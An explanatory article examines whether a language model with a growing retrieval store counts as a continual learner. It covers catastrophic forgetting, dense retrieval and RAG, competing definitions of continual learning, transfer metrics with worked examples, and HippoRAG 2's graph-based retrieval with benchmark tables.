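# Retrieval as continual learning: can a language model learn over time through a growing external store?

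## How a language model with an external store works

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for each possible next word, given the words so far. Its behaviour depends on its weights, typically billions of numbers, which a developer adjusts during training until the network predicts a huge body of text well. If the prompt supplies no information, anything the model can produce about the world comes from those weights. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because the weights are parameters.

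Many systems give a language model an external store, which is text kept outside the model's weights that the system searches when a question arrives. The operator can add text at any time without changing the weights, so some researchers treat a growing store as a form of continual learning, roughly the ability to keep acquiring knowledge without losing what was learned before. Others agree on how these systems work but deny that looking things up is learning.

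### Why a model's knowledge stops at a date

A developer trains a model on text collected up to some date, and the weights don't change after release. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model was released on September 1, 2026, and its reliable knowledge ends in June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 30, 2026 for the model of that name. A model's reliable knowledge can end months before its training data does. Anthropic puts the reliable cutoff for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in February 2025, but its page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of the training data in July 2025.

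Talking to a chatbot, or correcting it, does not change its weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article in Transformer, explains that when Claude seems to remember a user, the product is using chat information stored in a separate database.

### Catastrophic forgetting

More training can teach a network new material, but it can also damage what the network learned before. The network does not store each fact separately, and a single weight contributes to many predictions. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. They trained a small network on the addition facts involving one, then on those involving two. After a single round of training on the second set, the network could no longer answer problems from the first.

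It still happens in the kind of network that underlies current language models. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a very small one, with 2 million weights, on four tasks in a row: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1000. With each new task, accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. Then they repeated the run with replay, which means mixing old material into the new training. The quantity to minimise becomes

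total loss = loss on new material + λ × loss on replayed material

where λ sets how heavily the old material counts. They stored no old examples. Before each new task they froze a copy of the model and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks, and the forgetting disappeared. A similar method almost eliminated forgetting when they taught a 1-billion-weight Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips.

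So further training can cause forgetting, but doesn't always. Replay is limited by how much the model can store. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can hold 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. In their experiment, a 6-million-weight model that had already trained on 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Small models with very long training are closest to this limit, and they are popular because they are cheap to run.

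New facts seem hard to train into a model without causing forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports tests in which Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, had to learn unfamiliar facts. Ordinary further training worked but caused substantial forgetting, and so did LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. Some methods try to protect old abilities by reducing the influence of the words the model predicts worst. These methods did poorly on the new facts, which is unsurprising when those words are the new names and facts. Smaller training steps reduced the forgetting but also kept the model from fully learning the new material.

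### Three ways to add knowledge after training

*From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the options for continual learning into further training, model editing and retrieval. Further training can teach skills and styles as well as facts, but it risks making the model forget what it learned earlier and costs too much for frequent updates.

Model editing changes selected weights to alter the model's output about a particular fact. It takes much less computation than retraining, but it has little effect on related facts that should also change. An edited model might name a country's new president correctly and still give the old president's party when asked which party holds the office.

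Retrieval supplies a language model with text alongside the question, without changing the model's weights. How much this helps depends on the text retrieved. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested a 70-billion-weight Llama model with and without retrieval, scoring its answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct ones (the F1 score). On PopQA, a set of simple factual questions, the score rose from 32.5 without retrieval to 56.3 with a strong retriever. On 2Wiki, where an answer needs facts from more than one passage, the same retriever raised the score from 42.8 to 60.0. With Contriever, an older retriever, the 2Wiki score was 41.9, slightly lower than without retrieval.

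The three can overlap. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a hybrid that uses retrieved text as teaching material. A language model makes predictions using the retrieved text, and a separate module learns to correct the same model's predictions without the text so that they match. After this training, the system can answer questions without searching.

### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

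The standard procedure is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Its search step follows a pattern that *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) describes in detail. Part of the work happens before anyone asks a question.

First the system splits its documents into passages. Karpukhin and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 blocks of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (768 in their system). Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that lie close together. The embeddings go into an index, a data structure that can quickly find the entries nearest to a given embedding, even among billions.

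When a question arrives, a second encoder turns it into an embedding of the same length. The system ranks the passages by their similarity to the question and keeps the best k, usually somewhere between 20 and 100 in this work. A common measure is cosine similarity. *Dialog Inpainting* (2022) uses it for exactly this purpose, and with q and p standing for the embeddings of the question and the passage it is

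sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

The top line is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom line is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Karpukhin and colleagues use the example question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" In a simplified version with invented numbers, each embedding has only two entries, the first high for text about *The Lord of the Rings* and the second high for text about villains. (Real embeddings have no such readable entries.) The question's embedding is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the store holds three passages.

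| Passage | Embedding | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sala Baker played the villain Sauron in *The Lord of the Rings*. | (4, 3) | 24 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
| Darth Vader is the bad guy in *Star Wars*. | (0, 5) | 20 | 20 / 25 = 0.80 |
| Peter Jackson filmed *The Lord of the Rings* in New Zealand. | (5, 0) | 15 | 15 / 25 = 0.60 |

The right passage ranks first even though it does not contain the words "bad guy". A keyword search would have trouble here because it matches words rather than meanings. With k = 2, the retriever would also return the Darth Vader passage. A passage like this, which resembles the question but does not help answer it, is called a distractor.

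Karpukhin and colleagues rank by the dot product alone. This gives the same order as the cosine when all the embeddings have the same length, as in the table, but the orders can differ when the lengths do. For example, doubling the Darth Vader embedding to (0, 10) leaves its cosine at 0.80 but raises its dot product to 40, which puts it first.

In the last step, the system puts the chosen passages in the prompt with the question, and a language model, called the reader, writes the answer.

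The encoders have to learn to put "villain" near "bad guy". Karpukhin and colleagues trained them on questions paired with passages that answer them. For each question the training minimises

loss = −log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / ( e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻) ) ]

where p⁺ is the right passage, the sum runs over wrong passages p⁻, and sim is the dot product. The loss falls as the right passage outscores the wrong ones. For wrong passages they took the right answers to other questions in the same batch, plus one passage that a keyword search had ranked highly but that did not contain the answer.

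The retriever needed only a thousand training pairs to beat BM25, the standard keyword method. With the full training data, its top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of test questions drawn from real Google searches, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on one test set, SQuAD, by 68.8% to 63.2%. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect this is partly because the people who wrote the SQuAD questions had the passage in front of them and reused its words.

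The two encoders work separately, so a passage's embedding does not depend on the question, and the system can compute it once and keep it. As the store grows, the system runs each new document through the passage encoder once and adds a few entries to the index, without changing the existing embeddings.

### Two meanings of "non-parametric"

In statistics, a non-parametric model is one whose size grows with its data. A straight line fitted to points needs two numbers however many points there are, whereas a method that predicts from the most similar past examples has to keep all the examples. In writing about language models, the word usually means that knowledge is stored outside the model's weights. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which gave RAG its name, calls the index of Wikipedia passages the non-parametric memory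 and the weights of the model that reads them the parametric memory. A store that only grows fits both meanings, but a fixed-size store whose owner replaces old entries with new ones fits only the second.

Under either meaning the label belongs to the store and not to the whole system. Lewis and colleagues write the probability of an answer y to a question x as

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p_η(z | x) × p_θ(y | x, z)

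summing over the retrieved passages z. The first factor is the retriever's estimate that passage z is relevant. The second is the probability that the reader gives the answer after seeing z. The subscripts η and θ stand for the weights of the retriever and the reader, two trained networks with parametric knowledge of their own.

In their tests, both sets of weights contributed to accuracy. On questions from Google searches, one version of the system gave exactly the right answer 44.0% of the time. That fell to 41.2% when they kept the retriever's weights fixed while training the reader, and to 31.8% when they used BM25 as the retriever. The reader still got 11.8% of answers right when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

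Swapping the store while keeping the model's weights fixed shows what the store contributes. Lewis and colleagues built one index from Wikipedia as of December 2016 and another from December 2018, then asked the system about 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the wrong year's index, those figures fell to 12% and 4%. Even with the right index, the system missed about three in ten, although the test was favourable to retrieval because every question had the same form ("Who is the President of Peru?") and a single sentence could answer it.

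### Early history, 2019 to 2022

The nearest-neighbour language model came shortly before RAG, and it is non-parametric in the statistician's sense too. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, took a finished language model and ran it once over a body of text. For every token they stored the network's internal representation of the preceding words together with the token that came next, which made 103 million entries for a standard Wikipedia collection. To predict a word, their system finds the stored contexts nearest to the current one, turns the words that followed them into a probability distribution, and blends it with the model's own:

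p = λ × p_neighbours + (1 − λ) × p_model

Results are given in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In one comparison, storing text worked better than training on it. A model trained on 100 million tokens, with a store built from about 3 billion, reached 13.73, while the same kind of model trained on all 3 billion reached 15.17. When the subject changed, a store helped but did not match training. Adding a store of books to a model trained on Wikipedia lowered its perplexity on books from 34.84 to 20.47, while a model trained on books scored 11.89.

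In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a retriever and a language model together. The model had to fill in missing words, and training raised a passage's score when it made the right word more probable than retrieved passages did on average. The system answered 40.4% of a set of questions from Google searches correctly, compared with 34.5% for an ordinary language model 30 times its size. But each change to the passage encoder's weights made the index stale, because the stored embeddings came from the old weights, so a parallel job re-embedded the whole collection about every 500 training steps. When the researchers refreshed the index 30 times less often, accuracy in a development test dropped from 38.2% to 28.7%.

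Lewis and colleagues introduced RAG a few months later. They avoided that extra computation by keeping the passage encoder and the index fixed and training only the question encoder and the reader. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes two later systems, both from 2022: RETRO, in which a large store let a model match bigger ones, and Atlas, which did well on new tasks from a few examples and whose store could be updated independently of the reader.

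### What has changed since

The 2020 systems searched a store that people had prepared. The reader in RAG had 400 million weights, while current readers are far larger and can take in much more text at once. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Fable 5.1 accepts a million tokens, or roughly 555,000 words. That is about 5,500 passages of the size that Karpukhin and colleagues used. Their Wikipedia store is nearly 4,000 times larger than that, so the system still has to select which passages the reader receives.

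The model itself now helps choose what to retrieve. Anthropic's *Models overview* describes web search and code execution as tools its models can call, and Transformer counts the web searches of ChatGPT and Gemini as RAG. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, can search, read the results, reword its query and search again before it answers.

Agents also write to the store. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory for language models, describes systems that save records of their own attempts, including failures, workflows and pieces of code, for use in later tasks. The survey distinguishes this kind of memory from plain RAG, which mainly has to find the right entry. A memory system also has to decide what to save, how to handle conflicting entries, and what to delete. Because the model now writes some of the entries, a mistake it makes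 in one task can be retrieved in a later one.

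## What continual learning requires, and the argument that a growing store provides it

Whether a model with a growing store is learning depends partly on the definition of continual learning. Some definitions mostly concern avoiding forgetting, others concern improving over a lifetime, and a store can easily meet one kind but not the other.

### How researchers define it

The classical definition grew out of catastrophic forgetting. The problem is to learn task B without losing task A. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey, state it formally. A model meets a series of tasks in order, each with its own data and its own loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. At step k the model trains on task k, while the data from earlier tasks is gone or only partly available. The aim is to keep the total

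L₁ + L₂ + … + L_k

low, where L_i is the expected loss on task i. A model that changes too readily forgets task 1, and a model that hardly changes never learns task k.

According to Hou and colleagues, classical work rests on three assumptions: learning happens in a training phase before release, the weights hold what the model has learned, and updates are small adjustments to those weights. They regard these as early choices by the field that the goal of continual learning does not require. A searchable store departs from all three. A store that never deletes anything also violates a condition in the definition, because it keeps all the old data. Passing a classical test this way avoids the difficulty more than it solves it, though a user who just wants correct answers may not care.

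Andrew Lampinen's essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning more broadly, as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Lampinen thinks the field concentrated on the wrong problem, forgetting. Larger models forget less than the small ones used in most early experiments, and broad initial training reduces forgetting further. Developers already train language models in several stages on very different data, which would not work if each stage wiped out what the model learned in the one before. Even when accuracy on an old task drops, the network often still holds the relevant information, and retraining its output layers can restore performance. Lampinen does not say that forgetting has gone away, and the tests described earlier, in which a 4-billion-weight model forgot a good deal while learning unfamiliar facts, suggest that it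 hasn't.

Lampinen thinks the greater weakness of current models is that learning one thing does too little to help them learn another. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and the new concept may also improve their understanding of the old ones. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, yet they cannot always learn an unfamiliar field as efficiently as that background would suggest. Lampinen adds that a system may not need this ability to be useful, since a model that learns a new field slowly can still find new results in it.

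*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) defines continual learning as increasing competence as the world changes. The change may be a new subject. The task may also stay the same while the relevant facts change, as when a country elects a new president, or while the system's own earlier actions alter the situation it works in. When a fact changes, a good learner has to replace the old belief and leave its other beliefs alone. The paper calls the failure to do this "catastrophic memorizing". A conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026) similarly argues that a system has to revise its expectations when new evidence arrives as well as retain what it knew. A store that keeps last year's passage about the president alongside this year's has lost no information, but it may still supply the wrong name.

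Decades earlier, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, had defined learning without mentioning networks or forgetting. In *Why Should Machines Learn?* (1983), he described it as adaptive changes in a system that let it do the same task, or others of the same kind, "more efficiently and more effectively the next time". Changed weights can meet this definition, and so can a filing cabinet if it helps the office that uses it do better work. But the definition is easy to meet, because the improvement need not extend to any new kind of task.

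### Sorting methods by where the gain ends up

Several proposals from 2026 use a broad definition of continual learning and classify methods by what changes. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three levels in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-context | The text in the prompt | Until the session ends | A long chat |
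| Storage-based | An external store | Across sessions | Chatbot memory, RAG, an agent's saved skills |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or the structure of the agent | Across sessions | Training on experience after release |

They describe all three with one expression. The system draws its output for an input x from the probability distribution

p(· | z, x)

where z is the system's current state, which can include earlier messages, stored memories and weights. In a frozen system z never changes, so a given question always has the same distribution of answers. If z changes with experience, the same question can get a different answer next month. The expression is the same whether the change took place in the weights or in the store.

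Pacchiardi and colleagues give RAG as an example of storage-based learning, yet they assign RAG systems that update their index partly to the parameter-based level. Adding a passage always changes the index, so on a literal reading every growing store would belong to both levels. Whether the encoders' weights change would be a clearer test. Pacchiardi and colleagues also exclude one-off events such as the release of a new model, because their subject is systems that adapt continuously and without someone deciding on each change. An agent that saves its own notes fits that description, but a company search tool to which staff add a batch of documents once a year is closer to a new release.

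Hou and colleagues sort methods by when learning happens, how the update works and where the gain is kept. They list the weights and the harness, the software around the model, as places to keep it. The harness can hold memories, skills (reusable procedures, often code) and protocols (rules for how the system behaves). *Continuous learning requires durability, not weight updates*, an online note that builds on Simon, makes a single distinction, between changes that disappear with the session and changes that last. On that view, a system learns when it revises its standing instructions after a failure or adds a test that catches a recurring mistake.

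These schemes define a growing store as a kind of continual learning. They help researchers decide what to compare, and *angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests the three levels as possible milestones for the field. But the definitions don't establish whether a store makes a system better over time, so researchers have to measure that.

### Measuring forgetting and transfer

Harrington and colleagues give a learner a series of K stages in a fixed order, with an update at each stage. After each update they test it on every stage, including those still to come. The update may change the weights, edit the prompt, write to an external memory or do nothing, so one procedure can compare very different methods. (The eight methods they tried do not include a retrieval system.)

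The results form a matrix. R_{i,j} is the accuracy on stage j after i updates, and row 0 holds the scores of the base model before any update. Two averages summarise it:

backward transfer = 1/(K − 1) × Σ (R_{K,k} − R_{k,k}), summed over k = 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = 1/(K − 1) × Σ (R_{k−1,k} − R_{0,k}), summed over k = 2 to K

Backward transfer is the final score on each earlier stage minus the score right after the learner studied that stage. A negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer is the score on a stage just before the learner studies it minus the base model's score on it. A positive value means the earlier stages helped with material the learner had not yet seen.

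In this invented example, a maintenance assistant has to learn the manuals of three machines from one manufacturer, one manual per stage. One version trains its weights on each manual. The other keeps its weights fixed and adds each manual to an append-only store, which never changes or deletes an entry. The table gives the percentage of questions each version answers correctly.

| | Weights: manual 1 | Weights: manual 2 | Weights: manual 3 | Store: manual 1 | Store: manual 2 | Store: manual 3 |
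| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any update | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After stage 1 | 80 | 12 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| After stage 2 | 60 | 80 | 14 | 79 | 80 | 10 |
| After stage 3 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 78 | 79 | 80 |

For the version that trains its weights:

backward transfer = [(50 − 80) + (65 − 80)] / 2 = −22.5

forward transfer = [(12 − 10) + (14 − 10)] / 2 = 3

For the version with the store:

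backward transfer = [(78 − 80) + (79 − 80)] / 2 = −1.5

forward transfer = [(10 − 10) + (10 − 10)] / 2 = 0

The store forgets almost nothing. Its small losses could come from distractors, since passages from the newer manuals sometimes outrank the right passage from an older one. Its average score at the end is 79, against 65 for the trained weights, so a mechanic should prefer it. But having the first manual in the store did not improve answers about the second, whereas the weights learned a little from the first that helped with the second, perhaps how the manufacturer numbers parts. A system can therefore retain nearly everything it has learned without any of it helping with new material.

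The two averages don't measure how quickly a learner masters new material, which matters here. Lampinen's mathematician learns the next concept faster, but forward transfer, as defined above, measures only the score before any study of the new stage. A learner that starts each manual at 10% but needs half as long to master it would still have a forward transfer of zero.

The matrix can also miss questions that span two stages. Suppose the first manual states that the press takes the same filter as the pump, and the second lists the pump's filter as F-19. After stage 2, the assistant has enough information to say which filter fits the press. But if each test covers only one manual, neither test includes this question, and the matrix doesn't show whether the assistant can combine the two facts.

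When a fact changes, a correct update can also appear as forgetting in the matrix. If the manufacturer replaces F-19 with F-20, an assistant that gives the new number loses a point on the old test. Harrington and colleagues avoid this by testing changed and unchanged facts separately.

### The argument in five premises

The case for treating a growing store as continual learning can be set out like this:

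1. Learning belongs to the whole system, so a change outside the weights can count.
2. What the system writes to the store lasts, and it changes later behaviour.
3. New entries leave old entries intact.
4. The system combines new entries with what it already knows.
5. Performance rises as entries accumulate.

If all five conditions hold, a language model with a growing store is a continual learner under any definition above that doesn't require changes to the weights. If only the first three hold, the model retains what it was given, which is roughly what the classical definition was meant to capture.

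The first premise is about how to use a word, so no experiment can settle it. Simon's definition supports it, and so does the practice of describing a product by what the whole product does. A user who tells an assistant about an allergy wants it to take the allergy into account next month, and has no reason to care which component stores the information.

The part of the second premise about persistence is easy to establish, because files last. The part about behaviour is harder. An entry changes behaviour only if the retriever finds it and the reader uses it, and a store can hold thousands of passages that are never retrieved for any question. The system has not learned, in Simon's sense, anything from those passages.

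Something similar applies to the third requirement. Adding a passage leaves the old ones unchanged but can lower their rank in retrieval. A passage that ranked third for some question may rank twelfth after a year of additions. If the system passes only the top ten to the reader, the old passage is still stored but no longer used to answer that question.

Standard RAG has the most trouble with the fourth premise. It scores each passage against the question separately, so it can easily miss a passage that matters only because of another passage. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues say that it therefore lacks two abilities found in human long-term memory. One is associativity, which means drawing connections between separate facts, as with the press and the pump. The other is sense-making, which means interpreting large or complicated material such as a long story.

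In *Panini*, Rajesh, Holur and colleagues (2026) want the system to combine information earlier. People link a new experience to what they already know as they take it in, which saves effort when they need it later. With a plain store, the model does that work only when a question arrives, and it rereads the same raw passages for every question that needs them. To separate a continual learner from a system that merely retrieves, Rajesh and colleagues propose that the learner should reason over what it has stored, stay efficient as the store grows, and decline to answer when the store doesn't support an answer. These three criteria are sensible, but none requires the system to improve with experience, and a well-organised archive that nobody had added to for years could meet them all.

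The fifth premise is ambiguous because performance can improve in two ways. An assistant with three manuals can answer questions about more machines than an assistant with one, so adding manuals improves performance almost automatically. Lampinen's definition requires more than this wider coverage. An assistant would meet it if, for example, having fifty manuals made it better at diagnosing a machine whose manual it had never seen.

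### Who holds it, and how strongly

Few people who use the phrase "non-parametric continual learning" claim that ordinary RAG satisfies all five premises. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues are describing what companies do when they call RAG "the de facto continual learning solution for production LLM systems", and they credit its simplicity and robustness. But they argue that simple vector retrieval can't make the connections human memory makes, and they present a richer system as a step towards non-parametric continual learning. Rajesh and colleagues likewise call RAG the most common way to implement the idea, then ask what a "genuine" version would look like.

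The durability note makes a firmer but narrower claim. It treats weights and lasting written artefacts as equally real places for learning to happen, and its author is interested in what each does well or badly. It gives no reason to think that entries combine or that gains build on each other. Pacchiardi and colleagues also take storage-based learning for granted, partly because they are concerned with harm. If a system's behaviour can drift as its store fills, tests before release may not show how it will behave later. This concern depends only on the first two premises.

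Some commentators go further and expect written notes to provide most of what people want from weight updates. After each task, the model would write a few short notes, which go into every later prompt, and longer documentation, which it can search when needed. Suppose it reserves half of a million-token prompt for notes and adds 5,000 tokens a day. The space would last 100 days, and by then a newer model may be available to take over the notes and condense them. The plan requires the model to judge well what later sessions will need, which is difficult. The notes would also only supply information, such as how a particular company likes its reports. Greater general ability would still come from training the next model, so even these optimistic commentators are making a modest claim about the fifth premise.

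Lampinen is undecided about whether combining existing techniques would be enough. The essay lists retrieval and written notes as promising, but a prompt can hold only so many documents, and developers can't train a model on every session. A combined system might write notes, retrieve them when needed and later train the useful ones into its weights. Lampinen also suggests that the obstacle may be the sharp division between what a model learns in its prompt and what it learns in its weights. Animals have several learning systems too, but these overlap in time, with some changes in the brain lasting milliseconds and others a lifetime.

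Harrington and colleagues are more sceptical, at least about prompts. They conclude from their experiments that prompt-based methods alone fall short in most of the settings they tried, and that these settings call for "actual learning", by which they seem to mean changing the weights. Their test procedure, however, does not depend on where a change is stored. Some critics of retrieval argue on principle that learning requires compressing experience into something more general, which would rule out a verbatim store however well it performed.

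### Hard cases

Suppose a user explains a private notation to a chatbot, and the chatbot uses it correctly until the session ends and the explanation disappears. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from the prompt alone. Pacchiardi and colleagues count it as the lowest level of continual learning, but the durability note excludes it. Simon's "next time" does not settle the disagreement, because it is unclear whether the next time must be in a new session.

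Now suppose that the product saves the explanation and retrieves it a week later. As before, the model reads the explanation, uses it, and keeps nothing afterwards. Only the store kept the explanation during the week. Anyone who says that the saved version is continual learning and the unsaved version is not must therefore attribute the learning to saving and retrieval, which is the first premise again.

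A phone book that gains a new page is a harder case for the broad definitions. The book performs no task on its own, but a person using it can now reach someone they couldn't reach before, which meets Simon's definition. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* distinguishes systems that only become more efficient from systems whose knowledge changes. Putting the pages in alphabetical order makes the book faster to use. Adding a page changes the knowledge available to the person and book as a system, which is a more substantial change. But the new page doesn't make the next one easier to learn or more useful, so the book scores like the append-only store in the worked example, with almost no forgetting and no forward transfer. Ordinary RAG over a growing pile of documents is close to this, and someone who finds it absurd to say that a phone book learns has a reason to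 require the fourth and fifth premises as well.

Suppose an entry in a mechanic's notebook reads, "When a pump loses pressure, check the seals before opening the motor." The mechanic wrote it after working on one pump, but it also applies to pumps they haven't seen yet. An assistant that stored and used notes like this could show positive forward transfer with its weights fixed, because such entries describe how to work, not just facts about one machine. The skills and protocols that Hou and colleagues describe are entries of this kind. The benefit depends on what the reader already knows, since a mechanic who can't tell a seal from a gasket gains little from the note.

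The mechanic also remembers some of what they write, so part of the improvement may not come from the notebook. The example of a person with anterograde amnesia avoids this problem. They keep old memories and can follow a conversation, but they cannot form new lasting memories and may rely on diaries and written reminders. Language models are often compared to such a person, and the comparison is fair in most respects. A model can also adapt within a session, but anything it needs in a later session has to be written down.

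Most people would say that a patient who has to look up a new doctor's name at every visit has not learned it. They might still say that the patient and the diary together cope better each month. Both judgements can be true, and much of the dispute over RAG comes from treating them as incompatible. The diary can make up for a lot, especially for a reader as fast as a language model. But suppose the patient wrote on one page that the doctor has moved to the clinic by the station, and months earlier wrote on another that the station clinic closes on Tuesdays. The patient has to find both pages and connect them before setting out, and has to do it again the following week.

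## Linking stored passages so that they can be combined

The patient with the two diary pages faces a multi-hop question, one whose answer requires facts from two or more passages. Such questions test the fourth premise, that the system combines new entries with what it already has. Plain RAG is often bad at them. One remedy is to link related entries as they enter the store. HippoRAG 2, the richer system that Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues built, does this with a graph.

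### Why ranking passages one at a time fails

One of their test questions is "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" A passage about Hort, an American soccer player, gives his birthplace as Montebello, New York. The answer is in another passage, which places the village of Montebello in Rockland County but doesn't mention Hort.

Plain RAG scores passages separately, so the passage about Hort can't raise the score of the passage about Montebello. NV-Embed-v2, the strongest embedding model in these tests, ranked the Hort passage first. It ranked Horton Park in Minnesota second and Hertfordshire third, apparently because of the name and the word "county".

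An agent can work around this by searching for Hort, reading about Montebello and searching again. But it has to repeat the process for every question that depends on the connection, which takes a lot of reading. In tests by Rajesh and colleagues, IRCoT, a method that alternates between reasoning and searching, used an average of 10,745 tokens per question, compared with 705 for a single search.

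Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues test factual recall as well as association and sense-making, the two abilities they find lacking in standard RAG. Factual recall means finding a fact that a single passage states, such as the birthplace of the politician I. P. Paul. The Hort question tests association, and questions about whole novels test sense-making.

### How HippoRAG 2 builds its graph

Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *HippoRAG*, described the first version of the system (the lead author is the same). They modelled it on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need to form new memories of events. HippoRAG 2 keeps the graph and the method of searching it, but changes how a question enters the graph. When a passage arrives, the system does three things:

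1. A language model extracts facts from the passage as triples, such as (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello). The two phrases at the ends become nodes in the graph, and the relation becomes a link between them.
2. An embedding model compares the phrases with one another. If the similarity of two phrases exceeds 0.8, the system adds a synonym link. This can connect documents that use different wording for the same thing.
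3. The passage itself becomes a node, with links to the phrases it contains.

A new passage therefore joins the same graph as the old ones, and an old passage can gain neighbours without any change to its text. The system combines new entries with old ones in this limited sense.

The graph for MuSiQue, one of the multi-hop datasets, has 11,656 passages, 85,288 phrases and about 1.4 million links. Four in five of those links are synonym links, which connect phrases with similar embeddings. Only about one in ten records a relation that the language model extracted from a text.

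### From a question to a set of passages

The search first compares the question's embedding with the embeddings of the triples and keeps the five closest matches. For the Hort question, all five are about Hort: born in Montebello, born in New York, American, born on a certain date, and a soccer player. A language model then discards the irrelevant ones, which leaves the two about the birthplace. If it discards all of them, the system falls back on ordinary retrieval.

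The remaining triples determine the seed weights, which control where the graph search starts. Each phrase gets the average score of the triples in which it appears. Montebello gets 1.0, New York gets 0.989, and Erik Hort, which appears in both triples, gets 0.995. Every passage is also a seed, but its weight is much smaller because the system multiplies its similarity to the question by 0.05. The Hort passage gets 0.05, Horton Park 0.031 and Hertfordshire 0.028.

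Personalized PageRank then spreads these weights through the graph. It is a variant of the method that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. Imagine a walk that starts at a seed. At each step it either follows a random link, with probability d, or jumps back to a seed. A node's score is the share of time the walk spends there:

score(v) = (1 − d) × seed(v) + d × Σ score(u) × w(u, v) / W(u)

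The sum runs over the neighbours u of node v, where w(u, v) is the weight of the link between u and v, and W(u) is the total weight of all u's links. The system first scales the seed weights so that they add up to 1. HippoRAG 2 sets d to 0.5, which keeps the walk close to its seeds.

A miniature version shows how the Montebello passage gets a score. Suppose the graph contains only the three phrases and two passages. The phrase "Erik Hort" has links to both places, the Hort passage has links to all three phrases, and the Montebello passage has links to the two places. All links have equal weight, each phrase has a seed weight of 1/3, and the tiny passage weights are left out. Solving the equations gives:

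| Node | Seed weight | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase "Erik Hort" | 0.333 | 0.274 |
| Phrase "Montebello" | 0.333 | 0.255 |
| Phrase "New York" | 0.333 | 0.255 |
| Passage about Hort | 0 | 0.131 |
| Passage about Montebello | 0 | 0.085 |

The Montebello passage starts at zero and gets its whole score from the two places. Each place has three links, so the passage gets 0.5 × (0.255/3 + 0.255/3) = 0.085. A passage with no path to these phrases would stay at zero.

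In the real system, the top five passages were Erik Hort, Horton Park, Montebello, Hertfordshire and Hull County in Quebec. Horton Park still ranked above Montebello, probably because a phrase like "New York" has so many neighbours in the full graph that each receives very little weight. But both passages the reader needs are now in the prompt.

### What the links add

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared systems on seven datasets, with Llama-3.3-70B as the reader. NQ and PopQA test factual recall. MuSiQue, 2Wiki, HotpotQA and LV-Eval test association, and NarrativeQA tests sense-making. LV-Eval replaces names and keywords to make it harder for a model to answer from its weights. The comparison used 124 questions from LV-Eval, 293 from NarrativeQA about ten long documents, and 1,000 from each of the other datasets.

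Three of the rival systems also organise the store in advance. RAPTOR groups similar passages and summarises each group, then groups and summarises the summaries. GraphRAG extracts a graph of entities, divides it into communities and writes a summary of each. LightRAG builds a graph too, and searches it at both a detailed and a more general level. The table gives F1 scores.

| Dataset | No retrieval | Plain retrieval, NV-Embed-v2 | RAPTOR | GraphRAG | LightRAG | HippoRAG | HippoRAG 2 |
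| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NQ | 54.9 | 61.9 | 50.7 | 46.9 | 16.6 | 55.3 | 63.3 |
| PopQA | 32.5 | 55.7 | 56.2 | 48.1 | 2.4 | 55.9 | 56.2 |
| MuSiQue | 26.1 | 45.7 | 28.9 | 38.5 | 1.6 | 35.1 | 48.6 |
| 2Wiki | 42.8 | 61.5 | 52.1 | 58.6 | 11.6 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| HotpotQA | 47.3 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 68.6 | 2.4 | 63.5 | 75.5 |
| LV-Eval | 6.0 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 12.9 |
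| NarrativeQA | 12.9 | 25.7 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 3.7 | 16.3 | 25.9 |
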